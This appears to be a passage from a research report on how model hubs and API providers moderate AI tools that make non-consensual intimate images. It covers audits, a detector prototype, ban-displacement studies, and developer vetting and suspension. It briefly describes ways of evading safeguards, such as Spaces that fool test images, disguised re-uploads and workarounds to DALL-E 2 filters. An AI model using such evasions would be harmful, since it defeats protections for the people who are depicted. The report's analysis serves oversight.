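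Most of the few Spaces with a check used the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. The Space makes the picture, runs the filter on it, and shows the user either the picture or a message suggesting another idea. The filter is harder to get around on a Space because visitors, unlike people who download the generator, can't delete it.

The 3% figure covers only what developers wrote into their Spaces' code. Some Spaces pass requests to another company, which may filter them, and others may use a model that refuses some requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin also give no error rate for the language model that read the code, although it would have had to miss a great many filters to change the overall finding.

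AI Forensics' second study tested whether image-editing models refuse to undress people in pictures. The researchers identified the models behind the top Spaces in Hugging Face's image-editing category, as ranked by the site's default "relevance" setting. They then gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it once, in plain words, to remove the clothing. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers didn't try to get around refusals, so the other two might have complied with a less direct request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

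Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, but visitors probably try the top-ranked tools first. The two studies also sampled differently. One used a ranking by likes, which favours older tools, and the other used Hugging Face's own ranking by relevance, so the seven compliant models may not run in the Spaces whose code AI Forensics reviewed. But because filters are so rare, most Spaces built on those models would probably have shown the user the picture.

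Both studies left out private and gated Spaces, which could include well-run company tools as well as deliberately hidden ones. The code review also covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.5 million Spaces that Hugging Face had in July.

### What visitors asked for

The third study measured demand. AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which looked like working tools but only returned an error message after visitors uploaded a picture and typed an instruction. In one week the team logged 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

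The counts in this table come from Bouchaud and Semenzin's rounded percentages, so they are approximate. The groups overlap.

| Type of submission | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary editing, such as removing a background | 27% of all | 292 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a pictured person | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
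| Sexual and involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The 73% figure is doubtful as a lower bound for such tools, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they never advertised their Spaces for sexual content. People with ordinary requests, such as removing a background, can use almost any image editor, whereas people whom ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try an unknown Space. Someone who gets an error message may also reword the request and resend it. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so nobody can tell how many people sent the 789 sexual requests. The percentages describe one week of traffic to a few new Spaces, and an established photo editor might attract a very different mix of requests.

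Some of the 655 requests to sexualise a pictured person may not have been attempts to make NCII. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures were AI-generated rather than of real people, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable public figures, so a filter that blocks celebrities' names would have protected almost none of the people pictured.

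The number involving minors is the most sensitive to errors by the AI classifier because the group is small. If the classifier had wrongly marked 3% of the adult sexual requests as involving a minor, about 23 of the 53 would be errors. The remaining 30 requests, made in a week to demos that nobody had promoted, would still be a serious finding. AI Forensics later put the share at up to 4.5% of all submissions, or about 49.

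The researchers told Hugging Face their results before publishing them. They acknowledged that the audit might lead more people to these tools, but judged that silence would do more harm because so many people were already using them.

### Hugging Face's reply and an automatic detector

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, according to press reports that Hassan cites in her letter. It also said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked the company to explain by 20 August what had prevented this, how many Spaces it had removed and when it would finish its other work. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Hugging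 Face does not appear to have announced a specific change since then.

The technical objection is partly right. An API provider designs the format of the requests it receives, while a Space can be almost any program, and a hub can't easily insert a filter into a program it didn't write. But a hub can find out what a Space can do without watching every request, by testing it from time to time as an app-store reviewer would.

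AI Forensics built a prototype of such a test. The update on the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) is dated 5 August, eight days after the audit came out. The detector looks for image-editing Spaces that will undress the person in a picture. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that this takes two checks on the result:

- **Is it the same person?** Face-recognition software compares the face in the original picture with the face in the result and gives a similarity score. The tester chooses how high the score must be to count as a match.
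- **Is the result sexual?** A second program looks for exposed body parts, or judges the picture as a whole.

The detector requires both nudity and a matching face. Checking only for nudity would flag erotic pictures of invented people, which AI Forensics does not object to in principle. Any competent photo-editing tool would be flagged if the detector checked only for a matching face, because a user who changes the sky behind a friend wants the friend to look the same.

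Free, open-source software can do both checks. Sending test pictures to thousands of different programs is harder, but most Spaces work in similar ways. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces then trending on the site, 83%, or about 46, used Gradio, a toolkit that gives almost every demo a standard interface for automatic requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that their method can't reach the rest. Hugging Face might be able to, because it runs many of the Spaces on its own computers.

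The detector has other weaknesses. The similarity threshold is arbitrary, and a nudity check misses sexualised pictures of clothed people, which some visitors to the dummy Spaces had requested. The face comparison also fails when a user types a celebrity's name without uploading a picture, which would need a separate check. A dishonest developer could program a Space to recognise the test pictures and return harmless images, so the hub would have to keep changing the test pictures.

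Bouchaud and Faddoul report that in August the detector found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people, but not how many Spaces it tested or how often it was wrong. False alarms should matter less here than in the search for malicious code, which is extremely rare. If half of all image editors could undress people, and the detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, nine out of ten alarms would be correct.

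They give no cost either, but a rough calculation with invented figures suggests the scale. If a hub has 10,000 public image-editing Spaces, sends each one four test pictures and uses 30 seconds of graphics-processor time per picture, one round of tests takes

*10,000 × 4 × 30 = 1,200,000 seconds, or about 333 hours*

At $3 an hour, that is $1,000. Even if the true figure were 50 times higher, Hugging Face could afford it. Its chief executive, Delangue, said in June that revenue had passed a rate of $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The hub would probably spend more on staff to examine the flagged Spaces and answer appeals than on computing, and it would have to repeat the test whenever a developer changed a Space. But finding the harmful tools, which looked like the main expense for a hub, seems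 to be cheap for Spaces.

If a Space failed the test, the hub could demand a filter on its results before removing it, as with popular dual-use apps. About 15 of the Spaces in the code review already had such a filter, so the demand would hardly be extreme.

### Counting models for sexual video

A detector for Spaces does not cover the models that people download and run themselves. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied which of these models people use to make sexual videos. They started with the ten most popular families of open-weight video generators on Hugging Face, where a family is a developer's model and all the versions that others have derived from it. They searched for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's material to evade moderation.

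The table adds up the shares of the two families with the most sexual results in each place.

| What the researchers counted | Share of sexual results | Share of other results |
|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 85.6% | 39.7% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 77.8% | 64.9% |
| Videos on Civitai | 99.0% | 93.9% |

Two families clearly dominate, but the last row suggests that much of this is ordinary popularity, since they also account for nearly all the non-sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues name four families as disproportionately sexual, but only one has a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones on every measure. Each of the other three does so on just one. The researchers also use sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII, although some of it shows invented people or consenting adults.

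A hub with few moderators could still use this concentration by first examining new versions of the one or two dominant families, which is far less work than examining 3 million models.

In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues added a broader search of Civitai and Hugging Face for image and video models whose names contain coded words often associated with NCII or child abuse material. They found more than 29,000, most of them on Civitai. They caution that such a word is not a clear sign of what a model is for.

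The figure of 29,000 isn't a reliable minimum or maximum. Several of the search words are common and would also match harmless portrait models. A model that matches two words might count twice, and a search result doesn't show whether the model works or whether anyone has used it. The search could also miss many models, since 404 Media found that users who moved banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face gave many of them meaningless names.

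*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) used a stronger method. It analysed the information attached to thousands of models on the same two hubs and identified almost 35,000 that imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. This total is close to the earlier one only by coincidence, because the earlier study counted suggestive names rather than models of identifiable people.

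### Whether friction is worth the trouble

Kamachee and colleagues argue that removing capable video models from a hub can still reduce NCII even if copies are already on thousands of private computers, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They argue that many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and that extra steps will put off a large share of them even if determined users carry on.

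Their main evidence comes from online piracy. They cite Smith, who concluded in 2023 that removing links to pirated copies from search results increases legal sales by 11–14%. They also cite research by Danaher and colleagues in which people shifted towards legal copies after search engines ranked piracy sites lower. In both cases, anyone who looked hard enough could still find a pirated film.

The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can rent it cheaply, whereas someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate has no lawful alternative and may keep looking elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, which found that the websites of 34 providers of such images had over 24 million visitors in September 2023. But the people who typed requests into AI Forensics' unknown demos evidently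 wanted a quick free tool, and some of them would probably not learn to install a model.

Kamachee and colleagues also use Stable Diffusion as a natural experiment. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the first version on web data that included a lot of sexual material, then filtered it out for the second version in November 2022. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 sexual models derived from the first version and only 186 from the second. The company then appears to have dropped the strict filtering, and the researchers found 19,015 sexual models derived from a later version.

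Most of that drop reflects the second version's general unpopularity. The first version had 49 sexual derivatives for every 100 non-sexual ones, and the second had 20. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for the first version and 930 for the second, so non-sexual models also fell by a factor of about 80. Several Reddit users blamed the filtering for the second version's failure. If they are right, the filter caused both declines. But people could still use the first version, and the counts don't show whether total abuse fell.

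A company can more easily keep misuse difficult when the model stays on its servers. OpenAI kept its 2022 image generator, DALL-E 2, behind an API, filtered requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers found ways around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate images of individuals. However, a company with the same technical control may not use it, as the abuse of Grok at the end of 2025 showed.

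From this evidence, Kamachee and colleagues conclude that hubs that don't actively look for abusive models foreseeably add to the harm. The piracy research makes that conclusion plausible, particularly for casual users, but it doesn't establish how many of them would stop.

### Moderation by complaint

Hugging Face has often removed abusive models only after someone sent it a list. In July 2025, 404 Media repeatedly asked the company about thousands of models of real people and got no answer. More than a week after 404 Media's report, Transformer found that the models were still online. It also found one, available for almost five months, that people could use to make sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress.

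Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and a brief further search turned up many more of their models. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked Transformer to report anything it knew of. She didn't answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

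When Transformer checked again in June 2026, Hugging Face had removed the model of the actress and some or all of the other content from the uploaders in the first investigation, but most of those uploaders still seemed to have accounts. One user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of politicians and other public figures, and their purpose was plain from the file names. Transformer sent the links to Hugging Face, which did not reply before publication. The partial removal of cyberattack models that Stokel-Walker described in November followed no clearer pattern.

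These reports show that Hugging Face sometimes acts on a list of addresses without checking the same uploader's other files, though this would take a moderator a few minutes. AI Forensics also found posts on the hub that compared undressing services on quality and price, and their purpose would have been clear to anyone who read them. Like the outside tests of app stores, these reports can't show how much Hugging Face removes on its own initiative.

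Complaints work badly for the people shown in fake nude images. A woman who finds one of herself usually can't tell which Space or model produced it. If somebody has uploaded a model of her under a meaningless name, she won't find it by searching for her own name. Even if she does find it, she may have to show that it is for making sexual images. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content without consent but doesn't expressly ban models that imitate real people, and 404 Media points out that such models have other uses, such as satire about Vladimir Putin.

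404 Media found the disguised models using a spreadsheet from two researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had recorded the models that Civitai deleted. The spreadsheet listed a fingerprint for each model, which is a code calculated from the file's contents. The people archiving the models had built a website where anyone could enter a fingerprint and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the spreadsheet's fingerprints to block copies at upload. Uploaders could easily evade the block by changing any part of a file, which gives it a new fingerprint, but the archivists' website finds only exact copies.

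## Before-and-after evidence: where banned models go

The disguised copies on Hugging Face exist because Civitai deleted the originals in 2025. Researchers can treat a ban like that as a rough experiment by counting the models on offer, or the people using them, before and after the host changes its rules. If the numbers fall on one site and rise on another, some models or users have probably moved.

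Two counts can't show that the ban caused the change, because other things change too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a banned site's users visited rival sites on a typical day before the ban and 50% did afterwards. A news event might have made such sites popular with everyone, so that similar people who never used the banned site went from 30% to 42%. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second rise from the first:

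*(50 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 8 percentage points*

Only those 8 points count as the effect of the ban, and only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the ban. The ban must also not affect the comparison group, and nothing else may affect only one of the groups at the same time. The data must start well before the announcement, because people often act on a ban before it takes effect. The studies of Civitai fall short of these conditions, so they mostly show what changed and when, and readers have to infer the cause from the timing.

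### Civitai's bans in order

Press criticism of Civitai began in 2023. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes the safeguards that the site and its image-generation supplier announced after an investigation that year. But Civitai continued to host models of real people. It also introduced "bounties", which let users offer virtual currency for the best new model of a chosen subject. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a model of someone with no significant public presence online.

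On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It let models of real people stay but made them harder to find and stopped their makers earning money from them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

Copies appeared elsewhere within a day of the new policy. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined image models that break hubs' rules and found a spike in new entries in April 2025. An archive with no published content policy held 61.87% of that month's new entries, and 78.91% of the archive's new entries had arrived from Civitai on 24 April. The timing strongly suggests that the new policy prompted the copying, but a jump on a single day looks more like automated copying by a few people than thousands of separate decisions to leave. Civitai's own intake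 of such models also barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The April rules didn't satisfy the company that processed Civitai's card payments. In May, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on the 23rd. From then on, users could not start memberships or buy "Buzz", the currency they spend to generate images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

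On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned every model and image of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of film characters that showed the actor's face. Uploaders could retrieve their files for a short time before Civitai deleted them.

That notice helped the archivists. They had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and some of them shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media reported more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies amounted to roughly

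*5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%*

More than 10% must have survived, since people kept private copies and the archivists were still uploading. Many users had also moved their models to a rival hub, Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media (2025). But in July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described makers of these models as running out of easy places to host them. In its first two months, the ban seems to have made most of the deleted models considerably harder to get, though anyone who knew where to look could find thousands.

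### Why the payment companies got their way

Civitai needed a payment company to sell memberships and Buzz, but a payment company isn't a host, because nobody needs one to obtain or run a model. A host that considers removing one abusive product stands to lose only that product's fees, whereas Civitai stood to lose all its card income on a fixed date. Its critics could only damage its reputation, mostly among people who weren't its customers.

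Civitai also had few alternatives. It told users that its former processor still considered the site "outside their comfort zone" after the April changes. When users asked why it didn't reverse those changes, Civitai replied that specialist processors required them before beginning talks. The May ban was another condition of those talks, and Civitai had to complete it within the week.

New laws make the cause less certain. Civitai's announcement also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week and which makes publishing NCII a federal crime. Pressure from payment companies explains the deadline better, although those companies may have been worried about the same laws.

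Payment companies have serious faults as safety regulators. They had tolerated this trade for some time. In 2023, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe was handling payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography. When processors did act, their pressure led Civitai to ban diaper fetishes a month before it banned models of real women. Their power also depends on how a host earns its money, and they have much less over a hub that gives away most uploads and sells computing to businesses. Even Civitai partly avoided their pressure by accepting cryptocurrency, which *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives as an example of how sites adapt when a processor leaves.

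### Copies across eight hubs

Wang and colleagues also measured how far prohibited models had spread by 31 May 2026. They searched eight hubs for text-to-image models, including Civitai, Hugging Face and the archive, in four steps:

1. They read the policies of the seven hubs that had one, and listed every use that at least one of them prohibited or restricted.
2. They searched all eight hubs for 99 related words, which produced 42,906 candidates.
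3. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each candidate's title, tags, description and sample images, and kept the 28,948 that clearly turned text into pictures.
4. GPT-5 then compared those with the list of uses and found that 23,947 advertised at least one.

When two people checked a random sample of 500, about 88% of the categories that GPT-5 had assigned were right.

Wang and colleagues call all 23,947 models harmful, but their definition includes a lot of legal material. About 76% advertised sexual content and 38% used characters or other material that may infringe copyright; some did both. The largest group, 17,499 models for sexualised poses, breaks the rules of only three of the seven hubs. Only 935 models advertised the likeness of real people.

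That number is tiny compared with the almost 35,000 that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted before the ban. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Civitai was expected to remove all of them under its new policy. Openly labelled models of real people probably became much rarer. But the two studies used different search methods, and a keyword search would miss the disguised copies on Hugging Face.

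Two of the study's percentages are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models, or 9,760, were mirrored from another hub. They count each copy as a separate model, and the archive consists entirely of copies, so its 8,318 entries make up 85% of the mirrored total. The rate for the other seven hubs is much lower:

*(9,760 − 8,318) ÷ (23,947 − 8,318) = 9.2%*

The other percentage, 11.99%, is the share of the archive's entries (997 of 8,318) that people could still get after the original host banned them. All 997 came from Civitai, and they make up 4.2% of the full 23,947. Neither percentage is the chance that a banned model remains available, because calculating that would require the total number of models that hosts had banned. 404 Media's rougher figures are more useful for estimating that chance.

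The archive depends heavily on Hugging Face. It mostly lists models and links to files on other sites, and contributors are instructed to store the files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each. Hugging Face could therefore remove a large part of the archive's files by investigating a few hundred accounts. Uploading had also been concentrated among a few users on Civitai, where *Deepfakes on Demand* found that one user out of 2,804 had uploaded 975 models of real people.

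Uploaders make moderation harder. Around 80% of the repositories had missing or empty descriptions, which leaves users with little to report. Other developers misspell words that a filter might catch, or put links in a model's description to copies on other hubs in case one disappears. Four developers filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases so that a stolen copy might trigger automatic removal on a Chinese site.

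Language models spread in a similar way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that other people repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. One account had released 192 originals, and other people had published about 1,800 compressed versions of them. If Hugging Face deleted that account, most of the versions that ordinary users can run would stay up.

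### Availability and use

A model's availability doesn't show how much it is used, since hosted models may go unused and people can keep using a model after every hub has removed it. No published study appears to follow downloads of the same models before and after Civitai deleted them. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for the archive's entries and 1,549 for Civitai's. But an archive can copy a model's old download count along with its description, so the higher figure may largely reflect downloads before the ban.

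Wang and colleagues also found 3,930 entries for these models at two API providers. Those companies know how often customers use the models but don't publish the numbers.

Better evidence of continued demand comes from 4chan. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board where people upload photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. Users had shared links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as explicit. Almost all (98.7%) led to one archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63.0% of the models linked there at least once. So in early 2026, people were still recommending about 900 deleted models to each other.

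A shared link is a stronger sign of use than a file nobody mentions, though it doesn't show how many people downloaded the model. Cui and colleagues argue that the shared models helped make the images on the board, since both relied on similar underlying image generators. This is weak evidence, because many other models rely on those generators too.

The results also suggest that Civitai's ban could not have protected most of the people pictured. Of the models built to imitate one person, 98.6% imitated female celebrities. But about 56% of the 24,105 sexual images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities, according to a classifier that was right 88% of the time in a test. A user needs only one photograph to make a fake of a classmate or colleague with a general model that edits pictures or turns them into video. The photo app from the earlier example uses that sort of model, which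 a ban on likenesses of particular people doesn't cover.

*Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a Civitai user, counted 12% fewer images published on the site in the first four days of July 2025 than in the same days of the previous four months, on average. Users had also lost the ability to buy Buzz by card, which could explain the fall even if the content rules had no effect. They may also have been generating images elsewhere.

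### A better comparison, with a catch

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied a different closure from the same weeks. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos, shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the two events as one shock and look at activity on three other sites, two of them unnamed.

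For each forum that hosts fakes, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a mix of ordinary pornography forums on the same site, weighted to follow the fakes forum closely before the shock. Any gap that opens between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. As a placebo test, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary forum as if the shock had been aimed at it. A rank of 1 means that the fakes forum diverged from its control more sharply than any ordinary forum did.

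| Forum | Posts per week, compared with control | Placebo rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |

The first three increases are unlikely to be chance, although with only ten forums to compare, the *p*-value for the 4chan result can't be lower than 0.10. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity rather than suppressing it.

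There is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise. Site A's increase began in mid-March, before either event, perhaps because users expected the law or because a British online safety deadline fell at that time. 4chan had been offline for most of the second half of April. Civitai's two bans also fell in the same period. Most importantly, AI image and video tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase posts on forums for AI fakes but not on the ordinary forums used as the control.

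The size of the increase also suggests that former MrDeepfakes users account for only part of it, unless that site had become far busier by the end. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week.

### What Parler's users did

The best evidence on individual users comes from outside AI, from the case of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed its app from their stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January. It stayed offline until 25 February, when it returned on another company's servers.

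*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people who let the research company Nielsen track their computers or phones. The records covered reading as well as posting, across many sites. The study compared Parler users with similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler. The desktop comparison included 400 people and the mobile comparison included 596.

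| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

The shutdown reduced activity on Parler, but its users made up for it on other fringe networks. The researchers found no significant change in their total activity across all fringe networks, including Parler. Parler and Gab users had followed similar trends in December, which supports the comparison. However, these were exceptional weeks in American politics, and people who had chosen Parler may have reacted to the news differently from people who had chosen Gab.

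In the earlier displacement formula, *s* was close to 1 for visits. The study doesn't measure *r*, how harmful those visits were. In separate research, Binghamton University reported that people banned from Reddit or Twitter who moved to laxer networks became more active and more toxic there, but potentially reached a smaller audience. The increased activity and toxicity would raise *r*, while a smaller audience would lower it.

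Parler's case applies best to free tools that need no skill, such as nudify websites. Someone who loses one can open another in seconds, much as Parler's users opened Gab. The case applies less well to models that people must install and run themselves, because some casual users give up at each extra step. Parler's users were also unusually committed and wanted one another's company, so many had a reason to move together. A teenager who tries an undressing app out of curiosity may have no such reason.

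The comparison also fails for models that stay on a company's servers. Parler's users could have the same conversations on any network, but a deployer loses access to a proprietary model when the API provider cancels its key. The deployer then has to use a substitute, as the toymaker FoloToy did when it changed model suppliers, and the harm depends on how the substitute behaves. If it refuses more requests than the old model, displacement can make the product safer.

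The wider research is divided too. The piracy studies that Kamachee and colleagues rely on suggest that friction reduces piracy. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study which found that advertisements and visits to foreign sites rose within months after two large American sex-advertising sites closed in 2018. Like people looking for NCII, the advertisers had no cheap legal alternative.

### Sharing lists of banned models

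A model banned by one hub could reappear on another the next day. To address this, Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share identifiers or fingerprints of banned models, trace copies, and notify each other of each removal. A hub could then automatically check new uploads against the shared list.

Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet, which led 404 Media to the re-uploads, shows that a list of model fingerprints could work for exact copies. Their study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), had identified 33,804 Civitai models that imitate real people. Even if only Hugging Face used such a list, many of the archive's links would stop working, because Hugging Face is the archive's main store. Checking a fingerprint takes almost no computing, and Hugging Face wouldn't have to run the model or guess its purpose.

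A list of original files would still miss altered copies. Each compressed version of a language model is a different file with its own fingerprint, even when nobody is trying to evade a ban, so the list would miss most of the repackaged copies that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted. Hubs could also list accounts that repeatedly upload banned files, since accounts would be harder to replace than file names. However, a shared list of people needs much stronger protection against mistakes than a list of files.

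The hubs also disagree about what to ban. Civitai's ban covers a harmless model of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones, and Civitai adopted it partly because it needed a new payment processor. If every hub copied that decision, a few payment companies would in effect set the rules for all of them, and satirical models of politicians would disappear along with the abusive ones. Each entry should therefore state the reason for the ban and the evidence, so that the receiving hub can apply its own policy. A developer who wins an appeal on one hub would also need the correction to reach the others.

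Hubs also cannot publish the list. The archivists' website already turns a fingerprint into a download link, so a public list of the worst models would work as a catalogue for people who want them. And an archive with no content policy is unlikely to take part.

The list would help most with a narrow set of models that nearly every hub prohibits, such as those made for sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent. It would have to work fast. Cui and colleagues conclude from the survival of deleted models that hubs should focus on stopping harmful ones before publication. The copying in April 2025 supports that conclusion. The archivists needed one day to copy the models, while Hugging Face left the re-uploaded models online for more than a week after a journalist had publicly described them.

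## Case reports: API providers that vet and suspend developers

An API provider keeps the model on its own servers, so it can check developers before they start, monitor what they send and cut off their access later. OpenAI and Anthropic describe these steps in their instructions to developers. The best-documented suspension is of FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker whose talking teddy bear ran on an OpenAI model.

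### From sign-up to suspension

A developer can usually open a basic account with an email address and a credit card, but faces stricter checks when they want a particular model or feature. OpenAI introduced checks on organisations in April 2025. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the consultant Sean McHale compared them to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency companies follow to prevent money laundering.

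OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks and says a developer may have to pass one or both. For business verification, the organisation gives its legal name, address and sometimes a registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. OpenAI may also ask how the organisation intends to use its services. For identity verification, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one organisation. A developer who fails keeps any existing access, so the check protects only the restricted features.

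Anthropic asks for similar documents in some cases and uses an outside company, Persona, to check them, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. People who fail can try again several times and then contact Anthropic. OpenAI is less flexible, since its staff can't manually override a result. On OpenAI's forum, the developer ryanlldridge describes failing after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID. The account page then showed that verification was no longer available to the organisation. OpenAI allows retries or appeals for some checks, but this developer seems to have lost the chance through an innocent mistake.

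Automatic monitoring starts with the first request. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) rates the risk of requests to the GPT-5 model. If an organisation repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also withhold an answer from a user it finds suspicious until the answer passes further checks.

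According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when traffic looks like preparation for a cyberattack, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to its most capable cybersecurity models while human reviewers examine the activity. Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI won't store their requests, so reviewers have less to read later. For these customers, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. A deployer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

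Anthropic's warnings work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a warning to an API customer depends on violations across its whole account, and the customer can dispute it by email. Neither company's instructions give the thresholds. That is sensible, because abusers could otherwise stay just below them, but honest deployers must guess how close they are to a ban.

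OpenAI's published procedures are also narrow. The blocks on individual users described in *Safety checks* currently concern biology and chemistry, and the other set of rules concerns hacking. OpenAI bans many other activities, including endangering children, but it doesn't explain in the same detail how it looks for them.

### One key, thousands of users

If the photo app from the earlier example sends all its users' requests with one API key, the provider can read each request but can't tell whether a hundred abusive requests came from one user or a hundred.

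Suppose, with invented figures, that the app has 20,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and that 20 of them only ever try to undress people. The provider then receives 200,000 requests a day, of which 200 are abusive:

*200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1%*

Suppose a small nudify app also sends 200 abusive requests and nothing else. If the provider sets its threshold as a number of abusive requests, it will treat the two apps alike. If it sets the threshold as a share of all requests, the photo app will pass easily, and so will its 20 abusive users.

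OpenAI tells a deployer's users apart by a safety identifier, a code that the deployer attaches to each request. The deployer makes the code by scrambling the user's email address or account name, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. In the example of 20,000 users, OpenAI could see that all requests from 20 identifiers were abusive, block those users and leave the other 19,980 alone.

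Deployers have a good reason to send user identifiers, because without them OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over suspected hacking by one user. But OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* both leave the choice to deployers. If a deployer reaches the model through a gateway such as OpenRouter, the gateway has to forward the identifier too. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how deployers can set one for each request sent through the company's gateway.

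The scheme also relies on the deployer being honest. A deployer that wanted to hide an abusive user could attach a new identifier to every request. Even with an honest deployer, a blocked user who opens a second account gets a new identifier, so OpenAI tells deployers to prevent blocked users from signing up again. OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier, so a deployer whose customer is blocked by mistake may have to give that customer a new one, which is also how a dishonest deployer would hide an abusive user.

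### The Kumma teddy bear

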